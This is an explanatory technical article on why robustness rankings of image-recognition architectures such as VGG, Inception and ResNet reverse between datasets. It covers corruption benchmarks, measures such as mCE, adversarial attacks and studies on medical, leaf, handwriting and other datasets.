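# Why the robustness ranking of image-recognition architectures changes from one dataset to another

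## What a robustness ranking is and what it means for one to reverse

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one label for it from a fixed list, such as dog breeds or the meanings of road signs. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations called layers. A network's architecture is the design of its layers and the connections between them. An architecture must be trained before it can classify pictures. During training, a program runs labeled examples through the network and adjusts its millions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. One architecture can yield many trained models, depending on the data and the training method, so a result about one model may not hold for the architecture in general.

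Developers usually test a model on images from the same source as its training images. The share it labels correctly is its in-distribution accuracy. Robustness is how well a model withstands a change in the images, such as one caused by fog, a cheap camera or another hospital's scanner. A robustness ranking orders models by their robustness to such a change. A rank reversal occurs when model A ranks above model B on one dataset and below it on another, by the same measure of robustness. The two datasets may belong to different domains, meaning kinds of data with their own source and task, such as web photographs, chest X-rays or traffic signs. Reversals matter to anyone who chooses an architecture for one domain because it did well in another.

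### VGG, Inception and ResNet

Much of the research on such reversals compares three families of convolutional networks from 2014 and 2015. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. All three families became known for their results on the classification task of ImageNet, a large public image collection. The task has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

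Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built VGG almost entirely from 3-by-3-pixel filters, in networks with up to 19 layers of weights. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7-by-7 patch as one layer of 7-by-7 filters. If each layer takes in and puts out C channels (parallel maps of the image), the three layers need 27C² weights in total, while the single layer needs 49C². The three layers also apply three nonlinear steps instead of one, so they can draw finer distinctions.

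Inception uses several filter sizes at once instead of just one. In the modules that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 pixels process the same input in parallel, alongside a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each neighborhood. The module then joins all the outputs. Because 5-by-5 filters require a lot of computation, additional 1-by-1 filters first reduce the number of channels. GoogLeNet, the 22-layer version, had one-twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and was considerably more accurate.

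ResNet solved a problem with depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain stacked networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one did worse, with 28.5% error on ImageNet's validation images against 27.9%. It also made more errors on its own training images, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. Their remedy was the shortcut connection. A block of layers computes some function F of its input x, and the shortcut adds the input back:

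y = F(x) + x

If the best output for a block is its input x unchanged, training only has to push F toward zero, which is easier than learning to copy x through several layers. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and the largest network in the family has 152 layers.

Newer designs have since overtaken all three in accuracy. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, March 2026) reports 90.1% accuracy on ImageNet for EVA-02, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. A standard 50-layer ResNet reaches about 76%. Convolution has stayed more competitive than these three families, and the convolutional EfficientNet-L2 came second at 88.2%. General-purpose multimodal models, which take images and answer in text, were less accurate than the dedicated classifiers.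 The best of the five tested was GPT-4o at 76.4%, but the comparison left out the newer GPT-5 because of technical trouble with its interface.

The old families are still used, especially in medicine. *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (2026) chose among two VGGs, an Inception, a ResNet and the lightweight MobileNet because they are widely used in medical imaging. Researchers also still study the old families themselves. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), for instance, used several ResNets and VGGs in its exploratory experiments.

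### Corruptions, adversarial attacks and natural shifts

A corruption is an artificial degradation of an image. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, spanning noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions do not depend on the model being tested, and the score is an average over all of them. Every degraded image has a clean original, so the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

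An adversarial attacker looks for a change to the image, within a small size limit, that makes one particular model err. Accuracy under attack therefore measures the worst case the attacker can find, whereas accuracy on ImageNet-C measures an average case. Two models under attack usually face different altered images, and a model can look robust only because the search against it was weak.

Natural shifts arise when people collect data. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, give the example of a model that learns from one hospital's images and then performs worse on images from another hospital with different equipment. The second hospital's images have no clean originals to compare them with. That hospital may also have sicker patients or label images differently, so a lower score there combines the effects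 of all these differences.

Robustness of one kind does not guarantee robustness of another, even among recent models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for two large vision transformers, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, each with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet's labels on top of the unchanged network. SigLIP 2 scored 81.6% against DINOv2's 79.5% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test images, and led by 12 points on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. But DINOv2 did better on ImageNet-C, with an error score of 24.1 against 30.0. The two networks are similar in size, but SigLIP 2 was trained on images paired with text and DINOv2 on images alone, so this reversal between trained models cannot safely be attributed to architecture.

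### Shifted accuracy, accuracy drop and corruption error

Shifted accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that differ systematically from the training images. Accuracy drop is in-distribution accuracy minus shifted accuracy. The literature uses "robustness" for both, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders on the same shifted dataset. Suppose model A falls from 95% to 70% and model B from 85% to 68%. A has the higher shifted accuracy (70% against 68%), but B has the smaller drop (17 points against 25).

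For someone who must use one of the two models on the shifted images, A is the better choice, though only by two points. The drop in accuracy is of more scientific interest, since it measures how much of a model's performance the shift destroys. Its weakness as a ranking criterion is that a model that guesses at random shows almost no drop, because it has almost no accuracy to lose. Some researchers instead use effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the shifted images exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

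ImageNet-C has its own versions of both measures. Some corruptions do far more damage than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet. Write E(f, c, s) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Papers give it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better. AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, for example, and the 50-layer ResNet has a CE of 80 there, which means that it still gets about 71% of them wrong. A "good" mCE can hide a high error rate. The choice of baseline also sets how much each corruption counts, so two mCE figures with different baselines are not comparable.

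The relative mCE is the counterpart of the accuracy drop. It subtracts each model's error on clean images from every E in the formula before the division. These are the results for five of the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested:

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
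| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

On the same images, VGG-19 with batch normalization, a step that rescales the values passing between layers, beats the 18-layer ResNet on mCE but loses to it on relative mCE. AlexNet goes from last place in the table on mCE to first on relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better general accuracy, and that robustness "in itself has barely changed". A claim that a ranking reversed between two datasets therefore means little unless both rankings use the same measure.

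### Testing, training from scratch and fine-tuning

Studies of "the same architecture on different datasets" can mean three quite different experiments.

In the simplest experiment, researchers take one trained model and test it on new images without changing the model, as with the networks in the table above. The result is useful to people who already have a model and want to know whether it will perform well on different input. The experiment only works where the labels stay the same. An ImageNet model has no output for pneumonia, so researchers can't measure its robustness on chest X-rays this way.

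Researchers who want to know whether a design suits a kind of data train it from random weights on each dataset. In *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained 64 architectures this way on a single dataset of 50 computer-rendered forest scenes. The networks had to mark the tree pixels and estimate their distance rather than classify whole images. A wide variant of ResNet came second overall, while three of the four plain vision transformers failed, labeling almost everything "tree". Starting from random weights keeps earlier training data from affecting the comparison, but all 64 networks had the same training schedule and learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

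Fine-tuning takes a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, and continues its training on a new dataset. People with few labeled images usually work this way, and they want to know which pretrained model will work best for them. *A Transfer Learning Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2026) compares eleven pretrained models for this purpose, including VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18. A model may rank first in such a comparison because of its architecture or because of its pretraining, and one cannot separate the two effects from the score alone.

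A variant that needs less computation keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a small addition. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) used it on data from fiber-optic sensors. With 128 labeled examples per class, every vision transformer beat every ResNet, which is nearly the opposite of the forest result. Pretraining may not be the only reason, because the tasks also differ, but Lin and colleagues attribute the transformers' failure in the forest result to the training regime and warn that pretrained networks might rank differently.

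After training the architectures from scratch or fine-tuning them, the experimenter must still shift the test images within each domain to measure robustness, say by adding the same blur to X-rays and to traffic signs, and then compare the architectures' rankings in the two domains. If VGG has the higher ordinary test accuracy on X-rays and ResNet has the higher on traffic signs, their accuracy ranking has reversed, but their robustness ranking may not have.

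### Measuring how far two rankings agree

With more than a few models it helps to put a number on the agreement between two rankings. A rank correlation does this on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite order), and two versions are common. Spearman's looks at how far each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

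ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's version looks at pairs of models. It takes the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, subtracts the number in opposite order, and divides by the number of all pairs:

τ = (same-order pairs − opposite-order pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose three models rank A, B, C on one dataset and B, A, C on another. A and B each move by one place and C stays put, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Of the three pairs, A–C and B–C keep their order and A–B reverses, so Kendall's τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ)/2, here one third. With only three models, both coefficients are very coarse, since a single swap of neighbors lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5 and τ from 1 to 0.33.

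Two rankings of many architectures can be highly correlated and still have different winners. Lin and colleagues ranked 64 architectures on marking trees and on estimating distance, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings, but DenseNet-121 was best at the first task and InternImage-T at the second. A correlation that high can be relied on to rule out bad candidates, but it is much less useful for choosing between the top two.

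Both coefficients also leave out the margins between models. A swap between models a tenth of a point apart counts as much as one between models 20 points apart, even though small gaps can reverse by chance. In the fiber-optic study, the two best transformers traded places between the validation and test images of a single dataset. With fewer than eight examples per class, the accuracy curves also crossed, but so close to chance level that the order was meaningless. Rank correlations should therefore be reported with the scores, or with a measure that keeps the margins. One such measure is the model-by-dataset interaction, which is the part of a score due neither to the model's average strength nor to the dataset's average difficulty.

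## VGG, ResNet and Inception compared on degraded and attacked images

The first comparisons of VGG, ResNet and Inception on degraded images used only ImageNet, so they can't show whether the ranking changes between datasets. Their ranking is a baseline for later results on digits, tissue samples, leaves and handwriting.

### Distorted ImageNet photographs

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four networks with published ImageNet weights on 10,000 validation images, ten per class. The networks were VGG-16, GoogLeNet, a version of AlexNet, and VGG-CNN-S, which has only five convolutional layers. They blurred the images, lowered the contrast, compressed them as JPEG or JPEG2000, or added Gaussian noise, which changes every color value of every pixel by a random amount. They applied each distortion at about ten strengths.

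VGG-16 did best under every distortion at every strength. All four networks lost much of their accuracy under noise and even under moderate blur, while JPEG compression did little harm until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. Under noise, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet declined more slowly than the two shallower networks. Dodge and Karam suggested that deeper networks have more room to learn features that noise does not affect. GoogLeNet and the AlexNet version had seen slight color noise during training, but this should have helped them, not VGG-16. The study included no ResNet, which is a more serious limitation.

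VGG no longer ranked first on ImageNet-C once Hendrycks and Dietterich added ResNets to the comparison. ResNet-50 had a lower corruption error than VGG-19 on all 15 corruptions, with or without batch normalization in VGG. VGG-19 with batch normalization had a lower error than ResNet-18 on 12 corruptions and a higher error on glass blur, elastic distortion and pixelation. Even on ImageNet, then, whether VGG or ResNet is more robust depends on which ResNet is tested. ResNet-50's low corruption error also owes much to its accuracy on clean images. On relative mCE, which adjusts for that accuracy, it still does better than VGG-19 but worse than AlexNet.

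A companion test, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of slightly changing frames, such as a photograph that slides sideways one pixel at a time, and counts how often the predicted label changes. The VGGs were at least as stable as the ResNets on this test. Batch normalization made VGG-19 less stable on these sequences, although it had made the network more robust to corruptions. Both tests use the same photographs, so a change of dataset cannot explain the different rankings.

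### Eighteen ImageNet models under attack

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet models from seven families, including AlexNet, two VGGs, five Inceptions and three ResNets. The simplest of their attacks was the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes how the model's loss J (its measure of error) changes with each pixel of the image x, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label y:

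x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

An iterative version of FGSM takes many small steps and recomputes the direction at each one. A third attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses optimization to search for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. In the main experiments, the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random. Single-step FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the two stronger attacks almost always succeeded. Su and colleagues therefore compared models by the size of the change that the stronger attacks needed, and treated a larger change as a sign of a more robust model.

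AlexNet, the least accurate of the well-known large networks, was the most robust. For the six models on the frontier, where no other model was both more accurate and more robust, the required change followed a simple formula. For the iterative attack it was

largest change to any pixel = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(clean error)

Halving the clean error therefore lowers the required change by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02. With the models' published accuracies, the formula gives VGG-16 about two thirds of AlexNet's value, the 152-layer ResNet about half, and Inception-ResNet-v2 about 40%. Inception-ResNet-v2 combines the Inception and ResNet designs.

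The formula overstates how much robustness depends on accuracy, because it was fitted without the 12 models below the frontier. One small MobileNet had 59.1% accuracy, close to AlexNet's 56.9%, and was among the most vulnerable models in the study. Models from the same family had similar robustness despite large differences in size, so Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size.

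Each model was tested on 1,000 images, excluding any it mislabeled before they were altered. This gave less accurate models an easier set of images than more accurate ones, but the trend was the same on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly. Training was less well controlled, because the models came from several public collections.

The study shows no reversal between datasets, but it ranks the families in the opposite order from ImageNet-C. Under attack, AlexNet is the most robust and the large ResNet is less robust than VGG. On ImageNet-C, which uses corrupted versions of the same kind of photograph, ResNet-50 is more robust than VGG and AlexNet.

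### Digits and photographs

Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) compiled two datasets for *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures*, which makes it possible to check whether the ranking reverses between them. The first has 12,000 images of the digits 0 to 9 in 16 fonts, with random colors, sizes and rotations, on backgrounds cut from photographs. The second has 6,899 photographs in eight classes, such as airplanes, cats and flowers. They fine-tuned VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet on each dataset, starting from ImageNet weights. They also trained CapsuleNet, a shallow network whose units are small groups of neurons, without pretraining. They trained only on clean images, then degraded the test images in six ways, in steps of increasing strength.

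Roy and colleagues published accuracy curves with a written account of the order, but no table of accuracies:

| Degradation | Order among the pretrained networks, in the authors' account |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, gray or colored | The VGGs lose the least accuracy |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) | MobileNet does badly; no order given for VGG, ResNet and Inception |
| Gaussian blur and motion blur | The VGGs are more robust than ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on the digits |
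| JPEG compression below quality 20 | ResNet-50 and MobileNet fall sharply; the VGGs and Inception-v3 hold up |

CapsuleNet was less accurate on clean images but beat all of them under salt-and-pepper noise once a fifth of the pixels were affected.

Roy and colleagues report the same order on both datasets for Gaussian noise and compression, and a difference only for blur. They first limited VGG's advantage under blur to the digits, which suggests that VGG had no clear lead on the photographs, but not that ResNet or Inception overtook it. In a February 2025 revision, they dropped the restriction and wrote that VGG "generally" performs better than the deeper networks under blur. Their account therefore does not establish that the order reverses between the two datasets.

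On the photographs, the VGGs did poorly and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 did well under a single-step FGSM attack, where any wrong label counted as a success for the attack. This clearly reversed the order under Gaussian noise, and Roy and colleagues concluded that robustness to visible degradation does not predict robustness to attack. The FGSM result also contradicts Su and colleagues' study, where VGG resisted attack better than the ResNets. The two studies used different photographs, but their attacks also differed greatly in strength. Single-step FGSM is a weak search, so the contradiction is poor evidence that the dataset caused the reversal.

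Several features of the experiment could favor one architecture over another. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 took images of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG-19 took 256 by 256 and Inception-v3 took 299 by 299. In the earlier text, Roy and colleagues state that they degraded each image before resizing it. A blur was therefore a third wider, in pixels, at Inception's input than at ResNet's, while a 3-by-3 filter covers the same number of pixels in both.

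The new final layers also differed in size. In this experiment, they increased Inception-v3's trainable weights by about 130 million, from 27.2 million in its standard form to 157.1 million. ResNet-50 had 26.7 million, roughly its usual number. Fitting so many additional weights on a few thousand images may change how a network responds to degradation, regardless of its convolutional layers.

The test sets were small, with 2,000 digits and 1,175 photographs. At around 50% accuracy, sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,175 images. Roy and colleagues mention cross-validation, which rotates the images used for testing, but do not say how much the results varied. The ImageNet pretraining images also resembled the photographs much more than the digits, so a difference between the two datasets could come from pretraining instead of the test images themselves.

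Roy and colleagues attribute the order to depth, arguing that deeper networks are more sensitive to degradation. To test this, they joined most of VGG-19's convolutional layers to CapsuleNet. Accuracy on clean photographs rose by about 6% to 99.83%, but the hybrid was more sensitive to degradation than either original network. This is weak support for their explanation, because the hybrid also had larger input images and a different training objective from CapsuleNet. Depth can hardly explain why the hybrid was more sensitive than VGG-19, which has more convolutional layers. The ImageNet results also count against the explanation, since ResNet-50 beat the shallower ResNet-18 on all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

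### Twelve medical datasets

The best-known case of VGG overtaking ResNet comes from medicine. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) created corrupted versions of 12 medical datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound. They matched the corruptions to each kind of image, such as air bubbles for tissue slides and speckle noise for ultrasound. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained versions of AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on each dataset with the same settings, and averaged three runs.

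The scores use balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so that a common diagnosis does not dominate. BE and rBE are the counterparts of mCE and relative mCE. AlexNet again scores 100, and lower scores are better. All figures are averages over the 12 datasets, and the drop is the difference between the first two columns.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | BE | rBE |
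|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

ViT-B/16 is the most robust. VGG-16 ranks second in accuracy on corrupted images, and ResNet-50 ranks last. VGG-16 also beats ResNet-50 in each of the five groups of corruptions: digital, noise, blur, color and corruptions specific to one kind of image. Di Salvo and colleagues note that this contradicts results on ImageNet-C and suggest that training set size may be the reason. Their datasets range from 546 to more than 165,000 training images.

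They also describe VGG-16's drop as severe, because its rBE is above AlexNet's 100, although VGG-16 loses fewer points than AlexNet on average. The two measures differ because rBE divides the drop on each corruption by AlexNet's drop before averaging. For example, if AlexNet loses 2 points on one corruption and 20 on another, while VGG loses 4 and 16, VGG's average loss is smaller (10 points against 11). But its ratios are 2.0 and 0.8, which average 1.4, or an rBE of 140. A corruption that barely affects AlexNet can therefore dominate the score.

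By either measure, VGG-16 is ahead of ResNet-50 on medical images, while ResNet-50 is ahead of VGG-19 on ImageNet. The robustness ranking reverses between the two benchmarks, but it's less certain that the images caused the reversal. ResNet-50 was less accurate than AlexNet even on the clean medical images, which is surprising for a pretrained ResNet, so the common training settings may have suited it badly. The paper also reports the architectures' scores only as averages, so readers can't tell on how many of the 12 datasets VGG is ahead, or whether the order reverses among them.

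### Tissue samples and cervical cells

A pathology benchmark by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, does give separate results by dataset. They trained ten convolutional networks on two datasets, with three runs for each. PatchCamelyon contains 96-by-96-pixel pieces of tissue slides, and the network must decide whether cancer has spread to the tissue. LocalTCT contains 224-by-224-pixel images of cervical cells in six categories. They applied nine corruptions to the validation images, including blur, color changes, pen marks and air bubbles, at five strengths each. The corrupted error below is a plain average over all corruptions and strengths, without division by AlexNet's error. Ranks by corrupted error are in parentheses.

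| Network | PatchCamelyon, clean error (%) | PatchCamelyon, corrupted error (%) | LocalTCT, clean error (%) | LocalTCT, corrupted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10.34 | 23.16 (1) | 13.51 | 30.24 (4=) |
| ResNet-34 | 11.22 | 23.60 (2) | 12.92 | 28.38 (2) |
| ResNet-18 | 11.12 | 24.84 (3) | 13.23 | 30.48 (6) |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 10.39 | 24.89 (4) | 12.56 | 26.36 (1) |
| ResNet-101 | 12.00 | 25.15 (5) | 13.25 | 29.64 (3) |
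| ShuffleNet | 13.53 | 26.15 (6) | 14.53 | 32.91 (10) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.76 | 26.19 (7) | 12.96 | 30.51 (7) |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.68 | 26.60 (8) | 12.81 | 30.24 (4=) |
| AlexNet | 14.94 | 26.87 (9) | 16.06 | 30.64 (8) |
| ResNet-50 | 12.54 | 28.84 (10) | 12.96 | 31.61 (9) |

The two rankings by corrupted error have a Spearman correlation of 0.61. Of the 45 pairs of networks, 12 switch order between the rankings and one is tied on LocalTCT.

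VGG-16 makes fewer errors than ResNet-50 on corrupted images from both PatchCamelyon and LocalTCT. On clean images, VGG-16 makes fewer errors on PatchCamelyon, but ResNet-50 makes fewer on LocalTCT. Inferring robustness from clean accuracy would therefore give the wrong ranking on LocalTCT.

On corrupted images, VGG-16 does change places with two other ResNets from one dataset to the other. It beats ResNet-34 by 0.4 points on PatchCamelyon but loses by 1.9 on LocalTCT. It beats ResNet-101 by 2.0 points on PatchCamelyon but loses by 0.6 on LocalTCT. When the networks are ranked by accuracy drop, ResNet-34 is ahead of VGG-16 on both datasets. VGG-16 and ResNet-101 still change places, but each leads by only about a third of a point. There are no figures for the variation among the three runs, so margins like these may be due to chance.

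ResNet-50 does worse on both datasets than the shallower ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and the deeper ResNet-101, so its poor score does not represent the family. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compared the two on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images that MedMNIST-C also includes. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust across six corruptions. ResNet-18 had 90.7% accuracy on clean images, and its robustness score fell to 62.8% under one change in brightness and 76.8% under another. The study tested only ResNets on one dataset, so its results do not extend to VGG or Inception.

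### Cell images from other hospitals

Corruptions only imitate the effects of using a model in a new clinic. Zhang and colleagues also had a more realistic test, because LocalTCT's test images came from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training or validation images. They compared errors on different sets of images using the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1.

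On LocalTCT, the correlation between clean validation error and error at the new hospitals was −0.02, so the models' accuracy on familiar hospitals did not predict which would do best elsewhere. Error on the corrupted validation images was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The paper's introduction gives these two figures for PatchCamelyon, but the detailed results give them for LocalTCT and list 0.37 and 0.51 for PatchCamelyon.

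One reason for the failure is that eight of the ten convolutional networks in the table above have clean LocalTCT errors within one point of each other, between 12.56% and 13.51%. When models are that close, small differences between runs can determine their order, so a low correlation is unsurprising even if the new hospitals do not favor any particular architecture.

This result concerns ordinary accuracy at new hospitals. The order of the networks probably changed in many places, but a correlation over the whole group cannot show whether the order of VGG and ResNet changed. The evidence for using corrupted images as a substitute test is also modest. Each correlation uses 30 points, which is consistent with three runs of each of ten networks. Runs of the same architecture resemble each other, so the points are not fully independent, and the improvement from 0.37 to 0.51 on PatchCamelyon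 could easily be chance.

### Mango leaves and Tamil characters

In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks to recognize diseases in mango leaves, using a dataset of 4,000 images in eight classes. They then tested the networks under 19 types of image corruption. With ResNet-101's mean corruption error (mCE) set at 100, VGG-16 scored 63.4, a far larger advantage than in either medical benchmark. A small network designed for mango leaves did best.

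The ResNets had not learned the task properly, which undermines the apparent sharp reversal of the ImageNet-C order. On clean test images, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 reached only 67% and 68% accuracy, while VGG-16 reached 95% and Xception, a descendant of Inception, reached 94%. The abstract nevertheless describes ResNet-101 as highly accurate under ideal conditions.

De Andrade and colleagues followed the settings of an earlier study, which had also obtained poor results from the ResNets. Both studies used a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate in MedMNIST-C, though this may not be why the ResNets did poorly. The comparison mostly shows that a badly trained network also does badly on corrupted images. The reversed ranking in accuracy on those images is therefore weak evidence about the architectures' robustness.

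Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026), in *uTHCD-C*, offer a better-controlled comparison of VGG and Inception. They fine-tuned nine ImageNet-pretrained networks on 90,950 handwritten Tamil characters from 753 writers. Their ten corruptions include one that thins the pen strokes. They split the data into five parts and trained each network five times, holding out a different part for testing each time.

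VGG-16 with batch normalization was the baseline, so its mCE is 1.00 by definition. GoogLeNet scored 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across the five parts. The two are about equal here, whereas VGG-16 was ahead of GoogLeNet under every distortion in Dodge and Karam's ImageNet test, though that study did not mention batch normalization in its VGG-16. Preethi and colleagues tested no ResNet. They found larger differences between the old designs and two newer ones. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.75, and Swin, a vision transformer, scored 0.83.

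### Does the dataset explain VGG's advantage over ResNet-50?

VGG has a lower corrupted error than ResNet-50 on PatchCamelyon, LocalTCT and the medical average, but ResNet-50 has the lower error on ImageNet-C. The pattern is too consistent to attribute to chance in a single training run, especially since the medical results are averages of three runs.

Clean accuracy explains part of the change in ranking. ResNet-50 is more accurate than VGG-16 on clean ImageNet images, while VGG-16 is more accurate on clean images from PatchCamelyon and on the medical average. In each case the network that is better on clean images is also better on corrupted ones, so the robustness ranking could reverse because the clean accuracy ranking does. But VGG-16 also loses less accuracy under corruption on the medical images, and ResNet-50 has the better relative mCE on ImageNet. LocalTCT is the most informative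 case because VGG-16 has the lower corrupted error, by 1.4 points, despite being slightly less accurate on clean images.

Differences in training are the larger problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested ImageNet models without further training, while the medical studies first retrained the networks, often on far fewer images. The images, the corruptions and the training therefore all differ between ImageNet-C and MedMNIST-C. ResNet-50's clean accuracy was below AlexNet's, which suggests that the shared training settings may also have suited VGG better than ResNet. To rule this out, researchers would need to tune each architecture separately or train populations of architectures under controlled conditions.

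Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems and give less support for a reversal. Roy and colleagues reported no pair of networks that clearly switched order between digits and photographs under the same degradation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, VGG-16 ranked above ResNet-50 on both datasets. It switched order with ResNet-34 and ResNet-101, but each time the margin was 0.6 points or less on at least one dataset. The large reversals between VGG and ResNet appear only in comparisons between studies.

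## Training the same architectures on different datasets

Some researchers have tuned each architecture separately for each dataset, and others have trained many architectures under fixed conditions. Both groups nearly always measured in-distribution accuracy, so their results bear on robustness only indirectly. Two architectures that swap ranks between datasets on clean images will also swap ranks on blurred ones if blur lowers the accuracy of both by about the same number of points.

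### Five hundred architectures on nine datasets

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained 500 convolutional architectures separately on ImageNet and each of eight other datasets, starting from random weights each time. They drew the architectures at random from the AnyNetX design space, in which all networks have the same kind of first and last layers, with four stages in between. The draw set each stage's depth (number of blocks, up to 16), width (number of channels, up to 1,024) and two details of its blocks. They kept only networks that need about 360 to 400 million operations per image, roughly a thirtieth of what the 152-layer ResNet needs.

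Every block contains a ResNet-style shortcut connection, so the experiment compares depths and widths within one broad family and can't rank VGG against ResNet or Inception.

All 500 networks were trained in the same basic way, for 10 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet and 20 or 30 on the other datasets. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the ranking on each dataset and the ranking on ImageNet. The last column uses a reduced version of ImageNet with a similar number of classes, which is explained below.

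| Dataset | Classes | Images | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (museum specimens) | 291 | 63,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 43,000 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs of objects) | 100 | 60,000 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracks in buildings) | 2 | 40,000 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
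| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) | 10 | 60,000 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural (outdoor and street scenes) | 6 | 25,000 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Powerline (aerial power lines) | 2 | 8,000 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The insect ranking is almost the same as the ImageNet ranking. On the power lines and the scenes, architectures that do well on ImageNet tend to do badly. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that picking an architecture for these datasets by its ImageNet score would be worse than picking one at random. The zero for concrete means little, because nearly all the networks solved that task and so differed too little to rank.

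Random variation in training does not seem to explain the negative correlations. The power-line and scene rankings agree fairly well, which they would not do if they were mostly noise. Tuggener and colleagues also trained two mid-ranked architectures 250 times each on CIFAR-10, and the two sets of error rates barely overlapped.

### Class count, depth and width

ImageNet has the most classes of the nine datasets and the insect dataset has the second most, which suggested that the number of classes might affect the ranking. To test this, Tuggener and colleagues made versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and trained all 500 architectures on each. The ranking with 100 classes was very close to the full ImageNet ranking, but the agreement weakened with fewer classes, and with two there was practically none. The photographs still came from ImageNet, so a new kind of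 image can't have caused the change.

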